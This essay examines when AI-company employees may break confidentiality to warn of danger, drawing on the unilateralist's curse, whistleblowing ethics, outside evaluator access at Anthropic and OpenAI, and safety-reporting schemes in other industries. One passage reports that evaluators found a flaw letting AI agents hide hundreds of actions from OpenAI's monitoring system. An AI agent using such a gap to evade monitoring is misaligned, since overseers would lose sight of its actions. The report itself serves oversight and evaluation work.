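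Suppose n people know a secret that they ought to keep, and each has a chance p of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n people independently has a chance p of misjudging and wrongly disclosing a secret, the chance that everyone keeps it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one person discloses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 people and a 2% chance each, the chance that everyone keeps the secret is about 13%, so the chance of at least one wrongful disclosure is about 87%. If the company let only one of them decide, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be 2%.

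The chance that any one person wrongly thinks a disclosure beneficial, p, depends on how obvious the mistake is. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of the benefit is the true value plus a random error. If the harm from a disclosure equals one standard deviation of that error, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, and with four people the chance that someone acts is about 50%. Far fewer people would think a plainly disastrous disclosure beneficial. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst in disputable cases, which probably include many disagreements about AI safety.

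The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. This is rarely quite true, because colleagues often share evidence and persuade one another. If the 100 people worked in ten teams whose members always agreed, there would be only ten independent judgements, and the chance of a wrongful disclosure would fall to about 18%. If all 100 always agreed, the chance would be 2%, but they would all make the mistake together. The 87% figure is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate for any real company.

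The same problem arises when any one person can block something. If each of 100 employees could stop a launch, and each had an independent 2% chance of mistaking a safe launch for a dangerous one, someone would stop about 87% of safe launches. This is a good reason not to give every employee a veto, although a needless delay usually does less harm than a disaster.

### What colleagues' silence tells an employee

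Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse. They can do this by pooling their evidence, trusting their own judgement less, or following a group decision while still disagreeing with it.

Suppose the engineer and four colleagues have each studied the logs, and only she thinks they justify an unauthorised disclosure. Before looking, she thought disclosure was equally likely to be right or wrong. She also assumes that each of the five has a 60% chance of favouring disclosure if it is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Based on her judgement alone, she would be 86% confident that disclosure is right. If the other four independently judged that it was wrong, her confidence should fall to 19%.

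*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all agents, because those who know they are fallible act more cautiously. An employee who reasons this way has less need of a rule to restrain her. Bostrom and colleagues agree with the paper in theory, but they doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations.

This reasoning works only if the engineer knows why her colleagues are silent. If they think disclosure is right but fear losing their equity, their silence is not evidence about the logs, and she should still be 86% confident. Bostrom and colleagues accept that if a group already has a bias against acting alone, more conformity would make that bias worse. Staff at AI companies risk so much by leaking that they may already disclose too little. But the penalties cause much of that bias, and removing them entirely could bring back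 the unilateralist's curse. The curse therefore justifies some deterrent, but not necessarily dismissal for every breach.

### Whether the company is the right judge

Almost any rule that leaves the decision to one person would remove the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would work, provided that tall people are no more biased than anyone else. But an executive who approved a launch has an incentive to believe it was safe. She might prevent every wrongful disclosure and still suppress nine out of ten warnings that the public needed. The formula counts only wrongful disclosures, so it leaves out this failure. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that deference to existing institutions can mean deferring to "biased procedures or agents".

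The curse can also affect the companies themselves. If six developers could each release the same dangerous kind of model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 47%. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that large technology companies should take the curse into account before they release a new product to many people at once. An employee of the most optimistic developer may follow every internal procedure and still help her company expose everyone else to a dangerous model.

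Armstrong also thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. For instance, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch the danger. Similarly, a mistaken internal report does little damage if someone competent checks it, but publishing secret documents skips that check.

But he expects the curse to matter most where disasters are rare, regulation is weak or the technology is new, and he thinks future AI fits all three. Ordinary reviews may fail in the same areas. His example is scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged, they tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. These reviews were not designed for catastrophic risks. An AI company therefore has reason to doubt its own reviewers as well as its leakers.

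History provides some evidence against conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and admit that the principle of conformity might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the admission as a reason to reject their conclusion.

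They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. The first reply is plausible, but nobody has a complete list of mavericks to check it against. As for the second, AI staff would often find it hard to use such a vote, because an employee cannot ask the public about a secret without revealing it. She could try to guess how the public would vote, but she may easily assume it agrees with her.

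### When the right people make the wrong decision

In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. The company's managers listened, overruled them and approved the launch, and all seven crew members died. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still objected.

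OpenAI's reviewers of safety concerns ask whether the right people have sufficient information. Asking that might have caught the problem at NASA, but not the one at Thiokol, where the managers knew about the objection and still decided wrongly. A harm test is based on the danger itself, but its critics can fairly answer that danger is much easier to recognise after an accident. To be fair to managers as well as staff, a company would have to judge the disclosure by the evidence available at the time, not by whether anyone later died.

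A fair review protects nobody if it ends too late. Reviews can take weeks, and the Challenger engineers had only hours to make their case. A developer that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model, but it cannot take back poisoning instructions that someone has already copied. If it has published the model's weights, it cannot recall them. A leak by an employee may be just as irreversible, though, so urgency alone does not justify one.

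### What philosophers ask of a whistleblower

Ethicists have paid most attention to disclosures to the public, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) considers the most ethically difficult kind of whistleblowing. The business ethicist Richard De George offered a well-known rule of thumb for engineers, which Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. An engineer may go public about an unsafe product if:

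- the product will do serious and considerable harm
- she has told her superiors about her concerns
- her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board

She has a duty to go public if she also has:

- documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer
- strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm

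De George requires both serious harm and correct procedure. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that an employee who has met the first three conditions has given the decision makers a chance to respond. The water-supply engineer told her manager but did not try the hotline or the board, so under this rule she may not publish her logs. A confidential email to one specialist falls short of going public and may need less justification.

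His conditions are awkward to apply at an AI company. To have documented evidence, an engineer must keep copies of documents, which OpenAI may treat as theft. She may also need an outside specialist to judge whether her evidence would convince an impartial observer. And if an employee must exhaust every internal channel, a company can delay her by adding more channels.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a later version of the conditions that reduces the last problem. It requires the employee to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. EBSCO's overview of whistleblowing research describes similar exceptions for immediate danger and for cases where the employer could remove or cover up evidence.

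The philosopher Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory does not fit what is known about real whistleblowers. They often suffer greatly and fail to prevent anything, and some reveal wrongdoing that threatens no obvious harm. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who testified to the commission after the Challenger disaster, when it was too late to save the crew.

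Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. In his theory, an employee must speak out if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that this theory treats complicity as wrong regardless of the consequences. If Boisjoly's silence would have helped his company mislead the commission, the theory could explain his duty to speak out.

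The theory gives less guidance about preventing disasters. If a company used the engineer's tests to make a false safety claim, she would have a duty to correct it, but a salesperson who happened to see the logs would not, even if a whole town was at risk. Defenders of the older theory say Davis misunderstood it and misread some of the famous cases. They could add that Boisjoly's testimony may have prevented harm by helping to avert another accident.

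Bouville (2008), in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality*, objects to treating whistleblowing as a strict duty, because retaliation can be so severe that morality has to allow people not to report. This seems right for someone who would lose her home to deliver a warning that will probably fail, but less convincing if one safe call to a regulator could save many lives.

None of these theories settles what the employer may do afterwards. In a case about wasteful defence spending, the ethics board of NSPE, an American engineers' society, said that going public was a matter for the engineer's conscience and accepted that he might lose his job for it. The board treats probable or imminent danger to the public more seriously. Still, De George's rule covers only when an employee may speak. Showing that the company should not dismiss her for it requires a further argument, such as that a company should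 not punish people for doing what morality requires of them.

Jing also discusses Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, who see whistleblowing as part of how an organisation corrects itself. On their view, an employee who reports a fault is doing her job, so punishing her makes little sense. Jing objects that this works only where the organisation is already fairly open, and gives intelligence agencies as a counterexample. AI developers fall in between, since some publish long safety reports but guard their models' designs closely.

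### Three facts that change the arguments

The strength of each argument depends on how reversible the harm is, how independent the reviewer is, and how much damage the disclosure could do.

| Argument | If the product's harm is irreversible | If the reviewer is independent | If the disclosure itself is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see only part of the evidence | Weaker, as there may be no time to gather the rest | Stronger, as someone fair can gather it | Stronger, as mistakes cost more |
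| Leaked secrets can cause harm | Weaker, if the product would do more damage | Stronger, as staff have a safer option | Much stronger |
| Companies must be manageable | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger |
| One rule treats everyone alike | Little change | Stronger, as favouritism is less likely | Little change |
| The most mistaken person may decide for all | Applies to the company's launch too | Stronger, as one fair decision replaces many | Stronger |
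| Reviewers may defend their own decisions | Stronger, as nobody can correct them later | Mostly disappears | Little change |
| Harm may happen during the review | Much stronger | Little change, as fair reviewers can be slow | Weaker |
| Correct procedure does not make a product safe | Stronger | Weaker, if the reviewer checks the danger itself | Weaker |
| Managers can enforce common breaches selectively | Little change | Weaker | Weaker, as they have a better reason to enforce the rule |

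The case for putting procedure first is very strong when a company can easily withdraw a product, an independent expert is reviewing it, and the employee wants to publish the model's design. It is weak when the company is about to publish a model's weights, the only reviewer is the executive who approved the release, and the employee wants to reveal only that a team skipped a test.

The engineer's case is harder because her logs may describe an irreversible harm and also help someone cause it. Delmas (2015) discusses a similar conflict over state secrets in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*. She calls their unauthorised disclosure "political vigilantism", but thinks it can be justified if the person acts with suitable constraint and reveals something the public ought to know. For the engineer, constraint could mean sending only a short excerpt to one trustworthy specialist, though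 this would not count in her favour under a purely procedural test.

The engineer also has to judge these facts herself, and she may misjudge some more easily than others. She can often find out whether the reviewer approved the launch and whether the company can withdraw the model. She has more trouble knowing what a stranger could do with her logs, particularly if a detail that looks harmless to her completes information a rival or an attacker already has.

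## Rules that leave room for staff who break procedure to prevent harm

An employee who acts alone may be wrong about the danger, but if the rule has no exceptions, she can be punished even when she is right. Some organisations reduce this conflict by specifying in advance whom staff may consult. Others forgive certain breaches afterwards, or let any worker halt a task until someone has checked it.

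### The "Right to Warn" letter

Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, Platformer reported. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which Zvi reproduces in full:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested equity because of it.
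2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Only the fourth principle excuses a breach of confidentiality. The signatories accept that staff should not reveal secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, the signatories want staff to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

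The excuse therefore depends mainly on the company's procedure. The information must concern a risk, but the letter sets no minimum for how serious the risk must be. This dependence on procedure gives a company that wants to keep its secrets a reason to build a good channel. OpenAI's policy offers an anonymous hotline and lets staff write to authorities, but it would probably still fall short because it provides no anonymous route to an independent expert organisation.

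The letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the board considered the engineer's warning about the water supply and rejected it, she and the company could disagree about whether the process had failed.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that the fourth principle would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they thought it right, and that such leaks can be dangerous. He also feared it would damage trust between staff and managers, arguing that AI companies had let employees talk publicly about catastrophe because those employees kept confidential information to themselves. His first objection is fair for a company without an adequate channel, but too strong for a company with one, because staff there would have to try the channel first.

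Achiam would have preferred a narrower promise that protected discussion of risk only if it revealed no confidential material. But nearly everything an employee knows about an unreleased model is confidential, so this promise would mostly protect general warnings such as Jacob Coxon's.

Zvi thinks the first three principles should be uncontroversial but doubts the fourth. He suggests that some rules should stay strict even though people ought to break them in an extreme case. Those people would accept the consequences and hope that others reduce them. The company then doesn't have to draft an exception, but the engineer has nothing to rely on when she decides whether to break a rule. No major developer is known to have adopted the fourth principle.

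### What Anthropic's staff may tell METR

In October 2026, Anthropic named an outside organisation, METR, that its staff could talk to. It gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), staff may share information with these six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

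Such a list can replace much of the guesswork. In the earlier example, a routine talk with an evaluator was worth $50,000 to an employee, but she avoided it because of a 10% chance of dismissal. If a written list cut that chance to 1%, her expected loss would fall to $10,000 and she would have the conversation. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked for clear rules like these.

The engineer's logs probably contain nothing from the three forbidden categories, so at Anthropic she could show them to METR. She might still not learn whether the instructions would work, because METR's team may not include anyone who knows about water contamination. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters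 story. But the reported permission to share covers METR. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access, for narrow investigations, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

An employee can usually recognise customer data, but may not know whether a discussion that included a company lawyer is privileged. The ban on sharing architecture details also covers much of what Mikita Balesni worried about at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee with the same worry would know what she was allowed to say, but could tell METR only part of her concern.

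The agreement also bars Anthropic from vetoing METR's publications. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had already judged Anthropic's redactions in March, when it reviewed the company's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It read the unredacted text and used four criteria, including the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave.

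Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank does not choose its examiners. Experts quoted by Reuters raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both select their evaluators.

An evaluator holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for attackers, so companies have a reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

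### OpenAI's pilot and its embedded assessors

OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises.

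The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

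The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults without exposing the company's designs. What the public learned is less clear, because readers cannot judge how much a redaction matters if nobody is allowed to describe it. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in later evaluations.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said their access includes "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Apollo's team of six may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*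 (2026).

This rule is clear, but it makes Apollo a poor place to take a complaint. An employee who wanted to report that her team had skipped a test would have to accept that OpenAI would hear about her approach to Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, so they cannot easily find out which employees disagree with a decision and ask to speak to them.

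OpenAI also controls much of what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that before publishing a fact, Apollo must get a formal attestation from OpenAI or establish the fact independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's misunderstanding as a finding. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's readers will therefore know more about what is missing than readers of the summer pilot did.

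Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and Tomek Korbak called the November terms a quiet retreat from that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first phase may well improve, but for now an employee with an unwelcome concern has more freedom to talk to METR at Anthropic than to Apollo at OpenAI.

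### Asking an expert without sending the secret

An employee can also consult an outsider without her company's agreement if she leaves out its secrets. AIWI's Third Opinion service works this way. The engineer could not upload her logs, but she could ask a specialist how to tell usable contamination instructions from nonsense. If the specialist named three details that working instructions must contain, she could check her logs for them.

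An employee's own doubt is enough to start AIWI's process, and no executive decides whether her question deserves an answer. She relies on anonymity and careful wording for protection. AIWI cannot stop her employer from dismissing her if she reveals more than she meant to, and OpenAI's broad rule on unapproved channels might apply even to a harmless question.

The service suits general technical questions best. Someone asking whether an unusual architecture makes a model harder to monitor may have to describe that architecture. An expert who has seen no logs also can't say that a particular model is dangerous, so a launch team could easily dismiss the expert's opinion. There is no known public data on how many people use the service or what happens to their concerns.

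### Forgiveness for honest mistakes in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before it shares its findings. Under federal aviation rules, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

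The FAA may still learn of a violation from someone else. Its advisory circular on the programme promises that it will then impose no fine or suspension, although it may record the violation, if the person:

- sent NASA a report within ten days
- broke the rule inadvertently
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
- has had no other violation on record with the FAA in the past five years

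NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people trust the programme, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

The waiver would not help the engineer, because she emailed her logs on purpose. It fits Jasmine Wang's account of a mistakenly opened email much better. If Wang's account is complete, a similar waiver at OpenAI would have saved her job. OpenAI's research leaders have promised to be forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and a waiver would also put definite conditions on that promise.

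### The authority to stop dangerous work

American offshore safety rules require oil and gas operators to let everyone on a facility stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent danger, defined as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. Work resumes once the person with final authority on the facility decides the danger has passed or never existed, and the operator must document that decision.

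This rule is a harm test, but it lets a worker interrupt work on her own judgment only until someone else can check it and take over the decision. If she is wrong, the company loses some time. The rule doesn't let her tell outsiders anything.

Regulators introduced the requirement after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, which killed eleven workers. Transocean, the rig's owner, already had a policy that anyone could stop unsafe work. Yet the presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported that, in a survey a few weeks before it, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey asked about reporting rather than stopping work, but a worker who is afraid to report a danger is unlikely to feel safe halting an expensive operation.

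Fear was part of the problem, but the crew also misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. They had no reason to use their authority to stop work if they thought it was safe.

### A panel for professional disagreements

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its employees challenge a technical, legal or policy decision by filing a "differing professional opinion", even if nobody has broken a rule. The employee normally discusses the matter with a supervisor first. If that doesn't resolve it, management appoints a panel to examine the disagreement. The panel's members were not involved in the decision, and one is chosen from names the employee proposes. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The employee can also ask the NRC to publish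 the case file.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown its equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel disagreed with him the next year, and he lost his appeal. The plant kept running throughout, so the NRC might have acted too late if he had been right. But Peck got an answer on whether the plant should be allowed to run, and outsiders could read both sides' arguments.

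A 2018 NRC study of reprisals found that, despite the formal protection, some employees who had raised concerns or differing views believed they had suffered for it, and others were reluctant to speak up. These perceptions are not proof of retaliation, but they determine whether employees use the procedure.

### What AI developers could copy

The designs differ in what they ask of the employee and in whether a larger danger gives her more freedom.

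| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | What the employee gets | Does a larger danger help her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", fourth principle | No adequate channel, or a failed one | Not specified | No retaliation for telling the public | No, if it is a risk at all |
| Anthropic's METR agreement | Information outside the forbidden categories | Anthropic, in advance | Permission to talk to METR | No |
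| OpenAI's terms with Apollo | OpenAI's approval of the employee | OpenAI | Permission to talk to Apollo | No |
| Third Opinion | A question without secrets | The employee | Anonymous advice | No |
| Aviation waiver | A prompt report of an honest mistake | The FAA | No fine or suspension | No; an accident removes the waiver |
| Stop-work authority | Imminent danger | The worker, then the person in charge | A pause without reprisal | Yes |
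| NRC panel | A professional disagreement | A senior manager, after the panel reports | A review of the decision, and an appeal | Not formally |

The waiver for honest mistakes would be the easiest to copy. A developer could promise not to punish employees who accidentally breach its data rules if they report it within ten days, and it could keep this promise without revealing any secrets. But pilots trust the programme partly because NASA neither employs nor licenses them, while an AI researcher would be reporting her mistake to the company that could dismiss her. Sharing the lessons would also be harder. NASA can publish a warning about a confusing runway sign without hurting any airline, but a warning about a flaw in a model's design may be useless unless it includes secret details.

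Stop-work authority would need tighter limits at an AI developer than on an oil rig, because people are less likely to disagree about a gas leak than about a test result. In the earlier example, giving all 100 employees a veto would stop about 87% of safe launches. If only the five people who tested the model had a veto, that figure would fall to about 10%. The company could also limit each pause to two days, so that a false alarm would cause only a short delay. Ideally, the person who ended the pause would not have approved the launch.

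The NRC's procedure would fill the largest gap in the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither entitles an employee to a judgement on whether a safety decision was right. The panel can consist of employees who already have access to the confidential material, so secrecy is not much of an obstacle. Independence is harder to achieve, because senior people at an AI developer usually own equity in the company whose launch they would be judging, whereas the NRC does not profit when a reactor stays open. An outside evaluator could take one of the seats, though under terms like Anthropic's it could not see the evidence in a dispute about architecture. A panel would also be too slow to judge a launch planned for the following week, unless the launch were first paused briefly and the panel could extend the pause.

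In aviation and offshore drilling, a government agency can enforce these rules. Most countries have no agency dedicated to AI, so a developer could drop a voluntary promise when it became expensive. In California, a large developer could make the promise harder to drop by putting it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish and follow, although the developer could later amend the framework.

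None of the three official schemes excuses an employee who deliberately gives secrets to an unauthorised outsider. A developer could still decide in advance what would reduce the penalty, using some of the factors in the European Court of Human Rights' balancing test. It could ask whether the evidence at the time pointed to serious harm, whether the employee had tried the internal channels or had no time to, and whether the employee sent as little as possible to someone likely to keep it private. Someone with no stake in the disputed decision would have to judge these questions. The engineer's case would be strong on the danger and fairly strong on her choice of recipient, but weak on the internal channels, because she had a week before the launch and never tried the hotline. Under such a rule, she might reasonably expect a warning rather than dismissal.
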